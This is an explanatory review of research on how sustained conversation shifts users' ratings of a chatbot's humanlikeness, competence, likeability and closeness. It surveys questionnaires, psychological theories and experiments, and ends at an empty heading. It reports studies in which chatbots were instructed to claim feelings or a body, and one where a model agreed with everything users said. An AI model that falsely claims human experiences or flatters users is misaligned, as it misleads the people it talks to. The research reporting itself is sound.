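# How sustained two-way conversation changes people's ratings of a chatbot's humanness, intelligence and likeability

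## What do people rate when they rate a chatbot?

Researchers who study how people respond to chatbots usually ask them, after a conversation, to rate how humanlike, intelligent and likeable the chatbot seemed and how well it understood them. Many people now talk with the same chatbot for weeks or months, and researchers have begun to collect ratings after longer use to find out whether they change as the conversation goes on.

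A student might talk with a chatbot every evening for a week, complaining about a flatmate on Monday, asking for help with a statistics assignment on Tuesday, and discussing her father's illness by Thursday. After each conversation, she fills in the same form. She rates the chatbot on two dozen five-point scales, such as "machinelike" to "humanlike" and "unfriendly" to "friendly", and then answers a few questions about how close she feels to it. By Sunday, the researchers have seven completed forms and can plot her answers to each question over the week.

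The student is invented, but real studies have used similar routines. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted with ChatGPT for five minutes on five consecutive evenings and then completed one long survey. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) signed up for five daily sessions. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants returned once a week for four weeks and took the same survey after every chat.

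Sustained interaction can mean many turns within one conversation, where a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it, or repeated conversations over days or weeks. A user can have one without the other, for example by exchanging sixty turns in a single sitting or by sending two lines every morning for a month.

How the two sides talk matters as well as how long they talk. In a reciprocal exchange, each side responds to the other. The agent (this field's general term for a robot, voice assistant or chatbot) may also disclose things about itself, remember what was said earlier and adapt to the user. Someone who asks a program for the weather every day has sustained interaction with hardly any reciprocity. Viewers can feel close to a television presenter for years, but the presenter never answers them. Hwang and colleagues describe this as the key difference from chatbots, which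 can "talk back".

Programs have held a limited form of two-way conversation since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and returned a scripted line, often the user's own words turned into a question. People still responded emotionally, and *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) traces the "ELIZA effect", in which simple language cues draw deep emotional responses, to that work. Companion chatbots long worked in much the same way, answering prompts with prewritten replies, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

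A language-model chatbot composes each reply piece by piece instead of choosing from a stock of prewritten ones. It uses a neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it takes the conversation so far as input. It can therefore refer to a remark from twenty messages earlier, on a subject that no scriptwriter foresaw. If the developers also give it the logs of earlier chats, as Hwang and colleagues did, it can refer to what the user told it the week before.

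### The Godspeed questionnaire

The student's five-point lines come from the Godspeed questionnaire, probably the best-known form of its kind. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced it for rating robots, with questions largely rewritten from ones that other researchers had already used. Each line has two opposite words at its ends and the numbers 1 to 5 between them, a format psychologists call a semantic differential. The usual alternative asks people whether they agree with a statement such as "I like ice cream", but some people tend to agree with whatever they read. A semantic differential avoids this problem because it has no statements to agree with.

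Bartneck keeps the official form online. It has 24 lines in five scales:

| Scale | Word pairs (left word = 1, right word = 5) |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | fake / natural; machinelike / humanlike; unconscious / conscious; artificial / lifelike; moving rigidly / moving elegantly |
| Animacy | dead / alive; stagnant / lively; mechanical / organic; artificial / lifelike; inert / interactive; apathetic / responsive |
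| Likeability | dislike / like; unfriendly / friendly; unkind / kind; unpleasant / pleasant; awful / nice |
| Perceived intelligence | incompetent / competent; ignorant / knowledgeable; irresponsible / responsible; unintelligent / intelligent; foolish / sensible |
| Perceived safety | anxious / relaxed; calm / agitated; quiescent / surprised |

**Anthropomorphism** means seeing humanlike qualities in something that is not human, but writers also use the word for the humanlike things a chatbot does. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two uses. In one of its sample dialogues, a user confesses to being anxious at parties, and the model replies that it has found deep breaths helpful. That reply is a behaviour, which anyone can count from the transcript. Ratings capture only whether the user then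 perceives the chatbot as more humanlike. Xiao and colleagues define anthropomorphism as a joint product, in which designers supply the cues and users project something onto them.

**Animacy** is how alive the agent seems. Bartneck and colleagues start from the psychologist Jean Piaget's observation that young children think everything that moves is alive, and later only things that move by themselves. A cat is alive but not human, so ratings of animacy and humanness could in principle differ. However, both scales include the item artificial / lifelike. Tarlan and Erdal removed the repeat when they compared a humanoid robot with an animated avatar in *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024). The items inert / interactive and apathetic / responsive also partly describe answering, which any working chatbot does.

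**Likeability** mostly measures manners, meaning how friendly, kind, pleasant and nice the agent is. No item measures whether it is funny, interesting or worth talking to again. A user who has grown bored with a chatbot that is always polite can show this only indirectly, perhaps through the dislike / like or unpleasant / pleasant ratings, and will probably still rate it as kind.

**Perceived intelligence** comes from an older scale for intellectual evaluation. It covers good judgement as well as knowledge, with "responsible" and "sensible" counting as much as "knowledgeable". Because it measures only the user's impression, a fluent wrong answer can raise the score if the user does not spot the mistake. Some researchers ask a single question instead. Participants in *Tailored to you* answered "How competent was the AI chatbot you interacted with?", with separate questions on how useful it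 was and how appropriately it behaved. A rise in "competence" in one study and a rise in "perceived intelligence" in another are therefore related but not the same finding.

On the **perceived safety** scale, people rate their own emotional state, while on the other four they rate their impression of the robot. The reasoning was that people feel tense near a robot that seems dangerous, and Bartneck and colleagues tested the word pairs on people watching an industrial robot arm move at different speeds. A chatbot poses no such physical danger. Tarlan and Erdal left the scale out as not applicable to their study.

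### From five answers to one score

The score on each scale is the average of its answers, which Bartneck advises weighting equally. Suppose that on Monday the student circles 4 for dislike/like, 4 for friendly, 5 for kind, 4 for pleasant and 4 for nice on the likeability scale. On Sunday she circles 3, 5, 5, 3 and 5 on the same lines. Both sets of answers average 4.2, although she now finds the chatbot friendlier and likes it less. Averaging makes sense only if the answers measure one thing, an assumption researchers check with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for internal consistency.

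On the official form, "relaxed" is at the high end of its scale, but "calm" and "quiescent" are at the low end of theirs. Before averaging the perceived safety items, researchers have to reverse the answers on those last two scales by subtracting each one from 6.

A score of 4.2 means little by itself. Bartneck and colleagues warn against reading the scores as absolute values, because culture, personality and earlier experience with robots all influence them. They recommend using the scores to compare one version of a robot with another. For the student, the comparison is between evenings, or between her week with the chatbot and a week without it.

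The questionnaire also needs some adjustment for an agent without a body. Some of this is simple rewording: *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) changed "robots" to "agents". The last anthropomorphism item, moving rigidly / moving elegantly, is harder to adapt. Robots and animated avatars move, but a text chatbot does not, so the student has no movement to rate. She may circle 3 every night because no answer fits, or read the item as a metaphor for the chatbot's prose style.

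The first habit makes her score understate the change in her ratings. Suppose her answers to the other four items each rise by one point over the week, while the useless item stays at 3. Her average rises by 1.0 across those four items but by only 0.8 across all five, which is a fifth less.

Studies differ in the questions they use to measure a chatbot's anthropomorphism. Ibrahim and colleagues averaged four questions when people rated a text chatbot. *I am here for you* (2025), in which adolescents rated chatbots after reading short scenarios, used five questions, with none about movement and one that ran from "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly". Ho and colleagues kept all five original questions for ChatGPT. All three studies report anthropomorphism on a scale from 1 to 5, but their scores are not quite interchangeable because the questions differ.

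### Mind, empathy and attachment

The Godspeed form barely measures whether people think an agent has a mind; its closest item is probably unconscious / conscious. Researchers study this as mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to something. The usual version, from the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues, has two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). In Hwang and colleagues' list, agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, while experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. A user can rate the same chatbot high on one dimension and low on the other, for example by judging that it can plan and remember but cannot feel hunger or embarrassment.

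Recognising an emotion thus counts as agency and having one as experience. Empathy divides in a similar way into cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, and affective (or emotional) empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Participants in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) answered separate questions about how far the AI shared their feelings and how far it could take their perspective or understand their intent. Ho and colleagues instead used a ten-item scale of perceived empathy, with a slider from 0 to 100 for each item. One item, "The system understood my intentions", is about understanding, so a user could agree with it while being sure that the program feels nothing.

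Both of those surveys measure *perceived empathy*, the user's sense that the agent understands or shares the user's feelings. *Empathy toward the agent* is the user's sharing of, or concern for, feelings the user attributes to the agent. On Thursday the student writes about her father, and the chatbot replies that waiting for the test results sounds harder than any result could be. She rates the chatbot high for understanding her, so her perceived empathy has gone up. On Saturday she mentions that she will be away for two weeks, and the chatbot replies that the evenings will be quiet without her. She feels guilty and types an apology, which shows empathy toward the agent.

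People confuse feeling understood by a chatbot with feeling empathy for it because both are called empathy, and a headline that a chatbot "increases empathy" could mean either. In Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*, the researchers distinguish receiving empathy from providing it. A user needs only a fitting reply to feel understood, but to feel sorry for the chatbot they must credit it with some experience, or at least go along with the idea for a moment, as readers do with a character in a novel.

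Researchers also ask users about their bond with the chatbot. To measure closeness, they often use the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a row of pictures in which two circles, one for the user and one for the chatbot, overlap more and more. The user picks the picture that fits. Attachment is a stronger emotional tie that shows in reliance on the agent or sadness at parting from it. Another sign is proximity maintenance, the psychological term for keeping the other party within reach. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives the example of people who leave the companion app Replika open while they work, or make it part of going to bed.

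People can become attached to an agent without feeling empathy for it, just as they can miss a house they have sold without believing it has feelings. The attachment questions therefore cover only the user's side. Hwang and colleagues asked whether the companion was irreplaceable to the user, and whether the user could imagine becoming restless or troubled if someone took it away.

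## Why would ratings change as conversation goes on?

The student's ratings could rise, fall or stay level over the week, and a psychological theory fits each result. Most of these theories are older than language-model chatbots and were about strangers, college roommates, unfamiliar words or robots. They also concern different ratings. For instance, a theory of how people become close has little bearing on whether the student finds the chatbot clever.

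### Social rules from the first message

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues began testing whether people apply social rules to computers. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), they found that even experienced computer users did this in response to very slight cues. Participants rated praise as more valid and friendlier when a computer praised another computer than when it praised itself, and they treated two different voices as two different agents. The researchers called this approach Computers Are Social Actors. Nass (1996) extended it to teamwork, predicting that people would treat a computer as a teammate if they shared an identity with it and depended on it.

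Nass argued that people do this mindlessly. They have practised social rules so thoroughly that a few cues, such as words or a voice, trigger those rules even when they know they are using a machine. A chatbot supplies those cues in its first message. Nothing in this mechanism builds up over time, so the student should treat the chatbot socially from Monday on, and her ratings should stay roughly level all week.

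In another experiment in this tradition, a computer taught people something and then asked them how well it had done, while other people answered the same questions on a different computer. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it higher, much as people are kinder to a teacher's face. If the student fills in her form in the same window as the chat, politeness may push up all seven of her scores, which would raise the whole line without changing its slope.

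### Knowledge, prediction and company

*On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, uses three factors to explain why one person sees more humanity in a machine than another does. Computers Are Social Actors does not address this difference. First, people know far more about humans than about other agents, so they reason from that knowledge whenever it comes to mind and seems to fit. Second, they want to understand and predict what an agent will do, and treating it as a person with intentions helps them do so. Third, they want company, and people who lack it are more likely to find it in things that are not human.

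In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues ran five studies to test whether the need to predict a nonhuman agent leads people to anthropomorphise it. People anthropomorphised an agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable.

Two of the three factors suggest that humanlikeness ratings will fall over time. By Sunday the student knows something about this particular chatbot, such as its habit of ending every reply with a question, so she relies less on what she knows about people. She can also predict its behaviour more easily. The third factor, her need for company, could either lower her ratings or sustain them. If the chatbot meets that need, she has less reason to see it as a person, but if she stays lonely in the evenings, the reason remains. Ratings may also fall less for a language model than for a simpler machine, because a language model keeps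 producing fluent sentences that she has not seen before. The theory therefore predicts who will give high humanlikeness ratings more clearly than it predicts how those ratings will change.

### Familiarity and boredom

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) proposes that simply encountering something repeatedly is enough to improve people's attitude to it. The paper opens with the story of a student who attended a class at Oregon State University for two months in 1967 inside a big black bag. His classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and eventually friendly.

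In one of Zajonc's experiments, 72 people looked at invented "Turkish" words and said them aloud. Each person saw some words once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two not at all. They then guessed whether each word meant something good or something bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. Zajonc worried that practice in pronouncing the words might explain this, so he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, for about two seconds at a time. The effect held for all but one of the characters.

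Zajonc found that ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each exposure added less than the one before. If this held for the student, her liking would rise as much between the first evening and the fifth as between the fifth and the twenty-fifth. Her gain would also depend on how often she had used the chatbot before. Over five more evenings, someone who has already had 500 conversations with ChatGPT would gain less than a hundredth of what a newcomer gains. Zajonc used the same reasoning to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which their participants had already met thousands of times.

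Researchers later pooled 268 such curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall, in an inverted U. Zajonc also distinguished mere exposure from conversation, in which people reward, help and annoy one another as well as becoming familiar. Later psychologists disagreed about how familiarity affects liking between people. Some proposed that it breeds dislike, because the more people learn about someone, the less similar that person seems. Others had strangers talk to each other and found that liking grew.

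Repeated exposure can also weaken a strong reaction, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Psychologists call this affective habituation, or hedonic habituation when the reaction is pleasant. The student may be delighted on Monday that a program can joke about her flatmate, but by Friday she has come to expect the jokes. Researchers who study people's long-term use of agents call this novelty decay, and *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) names it as one of the field's critical challenges.

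Mere exposure and habituation are more compatible than they seem, because they apply to people with different initial reactions. Repeated contact can make a neutral stimulus more pleasant and a thrilling one less thrilling. Over the same week, a participant who is indifferent to chatbots could therefore come to like one more, while an enthusiast comes to like it less. If a study has similar numbers of both, its average rating may hardly change.

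### Closeness through disclosure

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how two people become close. They compared a person to an onion, with outer layers of facts that anyone may know, such as a home town or a taste in music, and inner layers of fears, values and unresolved conflicts. People become close by revealing these layers to each other. The theory distinguishes the *depth* of what they disclose, meaning how personal it is, from its *breadth*, which *Tailored to you* describes as the variety of topics and the detail and time given to each. Two people who discuss only one love affair, for example, have depth without breadth.

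The textbook chapter *Social Penetration Theory* describes how Altman and Taylor expected relationships to develop. People take turns disclosing, especially early on, and stay about equally open. Disclosure moves quickly through the outer layers of personality and then slows sharply, and most relationships stall before reaching a stable intimacy. When people withdraw, they do it gradually, one layer at a time. Arthur VanLear, a communication researcher, analysed conversations in developing relationships and found that only 2 per cent of the talk was intimate, while 65 per cent was about public matters.

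At each stage, people weigh the rewards of opening up against the risks. If you tell a new roommate a secret, he may laugh at it or repeat it. Early experiences count for more because there are fewer of them, so one bad evening out of two may end a friendship that would survive one out of ten. A clumsy reply early on should therefore lower the student's ratings of the chatbot more than the same reply a month later.

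A chatbot will not laugh at her or tell the flatmate, and Hwang and colleagues note that people tell agents highly personal things that they would not share with another human. She may therefore reach the inner layers within days, so closeness may rise early and then have little room to grow. Reciprocity is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no secrets to risk in return and can only produce sentences that look like disclosures. By varying those sentences in experiments, researchers can test whether users respond to them as they would to a friend's disclosures.

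Under this theory, talking for longer is not enough to make people feel closer. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes earlier findings that strangers become closer when they answer increasingly personal questions, while small talk does not have the same effect. A student who spent seven evenings working on statistics assignments with a chatbot would have no particular reason to feel closer to it. Even when users do confide in a chatbot, closeness may not grow steadily. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* cites studies in which users' relationships with agents strengthened and weakened as the rewards and costs they perceived changed.

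### When an agent falls short of what it seems to be

People also judge an agent against what they expected of it. Communication researchers call this expectancy violation. Someone who does better than expected gets a warmer response than someone who merely meets expectations, and someone who does worse gets a colder one. A fluent opening raises expectations, so if the chatbot writes like a thoughtful adult on Monday and forgets on Wednesday that the student's father is ill, her ratings may drop more than they would for a clumsy program. If she had expected a clumsy program, the same week could raise her ratings.

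The uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970, is a special case for appearance. Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost perfect. Small flaws then make the robot disturbing, and liking drops steeply, recovering only when people can't tell the robot from a person. Researchers still dispute the shape of this curve, and some have found no drop.

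Mori's curve plots reactions against humanlikeness, not time, so it predicts the effect of repeated conversation only with a further assumption. The agent might seem more humanlike as it talks and slide into the valley, or its eeriness might wear off. In *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots*, Kang, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2025) tested for such a change with Nadine, a very lifelike robot that they connected to a language model. They asked 68 students to rate Nadine on sight and again after a conversation, in sessions that averaged about six minutes. Average creepiness fell from 3.46 to 2.91 and pleasantness rose from 2.90 to 3.71. The researchers credit the conversation, which they say suited Nadine's face better than a scripted program would have. However, every participant talked with the same robot, so getting used to its face could also explain some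 of the change.

Ten years earlier, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, had tried to separate these explanations by having people meet a robot several times. Bartneck was a co-author, and the study used his likeability scale. The 58 Japanese students met either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man, or Robovie R2, which is plainly a machine. The researchers gave the android a childlike voice and jerky movements to make it more unsettling. Each student had a short chat with the robot and then two job interviews, in which the robot either nodded along or responded rudely. An operator in another room controlled the robot, and the visit took about an hour.

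Likeability depended mostly on whether the robot was friendly or rude. By the last interview, friendly robots averaged 3.97 and rude ones 3.20, though friendliness made no significant difference for the android. Eeriness fell for both friendly and rude robots, but only from 3.25 after the chat to 3.11 after the last interview, just short of statistical significance. The students also credited the robots with fewer traits such as warmth and sociability after the interviews than after the chat. Repetition alone may not be the reason, because the task had changed by then and half the robots had become rude. The study gives good evidence that an agent can become less eerie without becoming more likeable, because the two ratings were almost uncorrelated.

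### Liking and wanting

The theories so far deal with what people think of an agent or how they feel about it, but not whether they will come back. People usually want a thing about as much as they enjoy it, but wanting and enjoyment can differ, most clearly in addiction. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system drives wanting but not pleasure. Repeated drug use can make that system lastingly oversensitive in vulnerable people, who then crave a drug more and more without liking it any better. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the theory and discusses whether it also applies to behavioural addictions.

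Showing that chatbots act on the brain in this way would take a good deal of evidence, and a more ordinary process could also produce the same pattern. The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, whose work Altman and Taylor drew on, argued that satisfaction with a relationship depends on what a person has come to expect, while the relationship's stability depends on the best alternative available. Someone with nobody else to talk to late at night may therefore keep opening a chatbot that she finds dull.

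Either way, the likeability scale would show nothing unusual. Wanting would show up in how often the student opens the app, whether she plans to use a chatbot in future, and whether losing it would upset her. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial that measured this kind of wanting alongside liking.

### Predictions to test

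None of these theories is mainly about competence. The simplest reason for competence ratings to rise is that a longer conversation gives the user more chances to see the chatbot do something well, though it could also expose mistakes. Flat likeability ratings would fit Computers Are Social Actors, but they would also fit some people warming to the chatbot while others tire of it. Separate results for newcomers and experienced users would help distinguish these explanations. The originators of these theories did not have chatbot questionnaires in mind, so most of the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms.

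| Theory | Competence | Likeability | Humanlikeness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers Are Social Actors | Level | Level | Level | Level |
| Three-factor theory | No prediction | No prediction | Falls as the agent becomes familiar and predictable; higher throughout for lonely users | No prediction |
| Mere exposure | No prediction | Rises quickly, then flattens; may eventually fall | No prediction | No prediction |
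| Hedonic habituation | No prediction | Falls from a high start | No prediction | No prediction |
| Social penetration | No prediction | Rises while rewards exceed costs | No prediction | Rises quickly with personal disclosure, then slows; may stall or reverse |
| Expectancy violation and the uncanny valley | Falls after errors; rises if the user expected little | Falls if the agent disappoints or unsettles; may recover as eeriness fades | Falls when a mistake exposes the machine | No prediction |

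## What in a single conversation moves each rating?

Any change in the student's ratings over a week must come from the conversations or from her. Researchers have little control over her, but they can control how a chatbot talks, so they give people versions of the same chatbot that differ in one respect, such as friendliness, and compare the ratings. Most of these conversations last only minutes.

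### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, mostly young adults, chat with a version of Google's Gemini 2.0. They used hidden instructions, given to the model before each conversation, to vary the chatbot's warmth (how friendly it was) and competence (how capable and coherent it was) for 58 participants, and its cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Each quality was set to minimal, medium or maximal, so every participant met nine combinations. Participants had two exchanges with each combination and then answered ten questions on seven-point scales, for a total of 18 exchanges per person and just over 2,000 in all.

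The table gives the estimated change in four of the ratings between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Warmth | Competence | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | +1.3 | no clear effect | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 | no clear effect | +0.5 |
| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 | no clear effect | +0.9 |
| Closeness | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

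Competence had by far the largest effects. It raised trust and usefulness, cut frustration by about two points, and made people feel somewhat closer and more similar to the chatbot. Humanlikeness was the only outcome it did not affect, though friendliness apparently does make a chatbot seem more human. So a user could come to see a chatbot as more competent during a long conversation without finding it more humanlike.

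Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium versions. Medium competence brought 85 per cent of the full gain in trust, and medium warmth brought 78 per cent of the gain in humanlikeness. Developers train commercial chatbots to be friendly and useful, so the student's probably starts at medium or above on both. If so, making it even warmer or more capable on the fifth evening would raise her ratings only a little, while a cold or confused conversation would lower them by more.

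Changing one quality also changed how people rated the others. Maximal competence raised the chatbot's rated warmth by 0.9, and maximal warmth raised its rated competence by 0.4. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, telling the chatbot to show maximal cognitive empathy raised its perspective-taking score by only 0.3. Maximal competence raised that score by 1.0 and maximal warmth by 1.3, although different participants gave those ratings. Perhaps the empathy instruction hardly changed the replies, or perhaps people feel understood when they get a good answer in a friendly tone, and an extra display of perspective-taking adds little.

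The topic mattered too. The researchers assigned each participant biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationship advice. In the warmth and competence group, people rated the chatbot's humanlikeness at 4.09 on the two personal topics and 3.32 on the two factual ones, and closeness at 2.51 against 1.68. Ratings of competence, trust and usefulness did not differ. The comparison is rough, because as few as nine people in each group discussed a given topic, and no difference between individual topics remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, it suggests that ratings may change over a week because the topic changes. The student talks about statistics on Tuesday and her father's illness on Thursday, so her closeness rating may rise because of the subject, even if no closeness has built up over time.

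The experiment provides limited evidence about longer conversations, because participants scored each version after only two exchanges and met nine versions in a row, which invites comparison. A very poor version probably looks worse just after an excellent one. The researchers also suggest that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no significant interaction between the two. They did not ask participants how likeable the chatbot was.

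### Manner and information

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, used the Godspeed scales to measure likeability and perceived intelligence. They showed illustrated scenes with recorded speech to 140 older adults, whose average age was 66. In each scene, a voice assistant called Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert to Arthur, who lived alone, and then explained why. Each participant heard Robin speak in one of four manners: agreeable, disagreeable, extraverted or reserved. On rubbish day, for instance, the agreeable Robin said it thought a reminder might be helpful, while the disagreeable one told Arthur to take the rubbish out now.

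The researchers also varied the facts behind the explanation. Sometimes Robin cited something Arthur had told it earlier, such as his habit of taking the rubbish out on Thursdays, and sometimes it cited what the sensors in his home were detecting, such as a full bin. Every participant heard both kinds of explanation.

An agreeable manner raised likeability, trust, reliance, perceived empathy and the wish to adopt the assistant, but made almost no difference to perceived intelligence. Citing sensors instead of old conversations raised perceived intelligence, trust and several other ratings, but not empathy or likeability. Whether Robin was extraverted or reserved made no difference to any rating overall, although citing sensors raised trust more when Robin was reserved.

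The manner result is firmer than the information result. Mathur and colleagues tested directly whether agreeableness affected empathy more than intelligence, and found that it did by a wide margin. The sensor explanations raised intelligence by only 0.17 on the five-point scale. They raised likeability by 0.13, which was not statistically significant but is close to the increase for intelligence. Many participants also gave Robin top marks for intelligence whatever it did, with 39 per cent of the intelligence scores at the maximum. Ratings that high leave little room to rise, so the study could have missed an effect on intelligence, and an equivalence test could rule out only an effect of half a standard deviation or more.

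These participants watched Arthur talk with Robin and never talked with it themselves. Someone who watches a blunt assistant order a stranger about may judge it differently from someone it is ordering about.

Kadambi and colleagues found that a friendly manner raises competence ratings a little, and a small pilot had a similar result. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to act out a computer problem in a given mood, such as Word crashing at the end of a bad day. Fourteen got a chatbot that responded to their emotions, and 16 got one instructed to stay stoic. About two-thirds reported that the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet those with the emotional chatbot agreed more strongly that it had the necessary knowledge, averaging 4.36 out of 5 against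 3.44. This is weak evidence, because the study was a class project with a convenience sample. The emotional chatbot also sent more replies per person, 6.5 against about 4.3, so it had more chances to look knowledgeable.

### What appears after the first reply

In all of these experiments the researchers fixed the chatbot's style in advance. In an ordinary conversation its behaviour also depends on what the user has just written, and some behaviours may not appear until later. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a list of 14 behaviours that might make a chatbot seem human. These fall into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as emotions and desires, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation of the user's feelings.

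They then had one language model play the user in five-turn conversations with four chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot had 960 conversations, which began with questions such as what it had most enjoyed doing as a child. Three language models, one of them the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet being tested, checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours. For the fourteenth, the researchers counted uses of "I" and similar words. The four chatbots behaved much alike. Relationship-building behaviours were the most common group, and conversations about friendship and life coaching contained more humanlike behaviour than those about careers or planning a trip.

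For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed them in those conversations. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because a rare behaviour has more opportunities to appear in the four later replies than in the first. The pattern therefore doesn't show that chatbots become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. Suppose a behaviour always has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each reply. Among the five-turn conversations that contain it at all, it will first appear after the opening reply in 76 per cent.

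Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to be humanlike if the previous one was, especially for rarer behaviours such as claims to have a body. This is better evidence that humanlike behaviour builds on itself. A remark about a childhood stays in the model's input, so it could well lead to another. Differences between conversations may also explain part of the pattern, because a user who keeps asking about childhoods will keep getting answers about them.

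The labels are also less reliable for some behaviours than for others. Pairs of human raters agreed only 56 per cent of the time on whether a reply showed empathy, little better than chance, but 87 per cent of the time on whether it claimed a personal history.

To find out whether these behaviours affect real users, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told one version to use "I", claim feelings and a body, make friends, and accept if a user asked it to go for a run. They told the other to do none of this. On the four Godspeed questions, the humanlike version averaged 4.00 and the plain one 3.25. The gap was largest for machinelike / humanlike, at nearly a full point, and smallest for fake / natural, at half a point.

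As an indirect measure, the researchers also asked participants to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph. A program then estimated whether the writer was treating it as a person or a thing by comparing how well a pronoun such as "she" would fit in place of the chatbot with how well "it" would. The median description of the humanlike version was about four times as likely to fit a human pronoun as a non-human one, against three times for the plain version. This difference was significant but much less striking than the gap on the questionnaire. Even the version that denied having human qualities got descriptions that leaned towards a person, as Nass would have expected.

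Participants rated the chatbot only once, at the end, so the experiment links ratings to behaviour but can't show how they changed from turn to turn. It also compared extremes of behaviour, such as claiming to go running, which few commercial chatbots do.

### Deeper questions and closeness

Social penetration theory predicts that two people become closer as they disclose more personal things to each other. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs and humans be friends?*, tested whether the same happens with a language model. They adapted a series of increasingly personal questions that the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues had written for pairs of strangers. In their first experiment, 29 young South Koreans discussed 33 of these questions with GPT-4o, in three rounds of up to 15 minutes. The researchers told them they were talking to a person in another room.

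After each round, participants rated how close the relationship was compared with their other relationships and with other people's. On a seven-point scale, closeness rose from 2.27 after the first round to 2.68 after the second and 3.52 after the third. A separate score, combining how much they liked the partner with how much they would like to work with them on a project, rose from 4.63 to 5.30 overall, but the change from the second round to the third was not significant. In a second experiment with 53 people, closeness rose again while the combined score did not change significantly. Closeness can therefore rise without a significant change in liking within a single sitting of well under an hour.

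Hong and colleagues attribute the rise to gradual disclosure, but every participant went through the same three rounds in the same order. No comparison group spent the same amount of time on only light questions, so the extra conversation time alone might have caused the rise.

The researchers also tested similarity, which they called reciprocity. They used a questionnaire to give the model a personality that matched the participant's, opposed it or was neutral. In the first experiment people felt closer to the opposite personality than to the matching one, and in the second the personality made no significant difference. Some participants had found the matching partner suspicious, and one said it seemed to be repeating their questionnaire answers back to them.

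The third factor they examined was naturalness. In the first experiment, people complained that the partner wrote too formally and agreed with everything they said, and one wished it had challenged their thoughts. For the second experiment, the researchers had the model review each draft reply, make it more colloquial and express empathy only where its assigned personality fitted the user's concern. Closeness after the first round was higher in the second experiment (2.86 against 2.26), but the two experiments involved different people and took place months apart. A side effect of the revision was that nearly a fifth of participants with a matching or neutral partner found its empathy or positivity excessive. One compared it to Joy, the relentlessly cheerful character in the film *Inside Out*.

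*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) included the small-talk group that Hong and colleagues' study lacked. It recruited 492 students in Germany for a 15-minute online version of Aron's method, known as the Fast Friends procedure. Participants typed answers to eight questions and read their partner's answer after each one. Some got small-talk questions, while others got personal ones, such as a question about their most treasured memory. Before and after the exchange, they rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-picture version of the overlapping-circles scale.

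Among the 322 people who thought they were talking to another student, closeness rose by about one point after small talk and slightly more after personal questions. Final closeness averaged 4.06 after small talk and 4.17 after personal questions, a difference that was not significant. This counts against Hong and colleagues' explanation and differs from earlier findings that small talk does little for strangers. Eight questions may be too few for depth to matter. But if 15 minutes of small talk can bring people closer, a rise in closeness during a conversation is not enough to show that deeper disclosure caused it.

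### What the agent discloses

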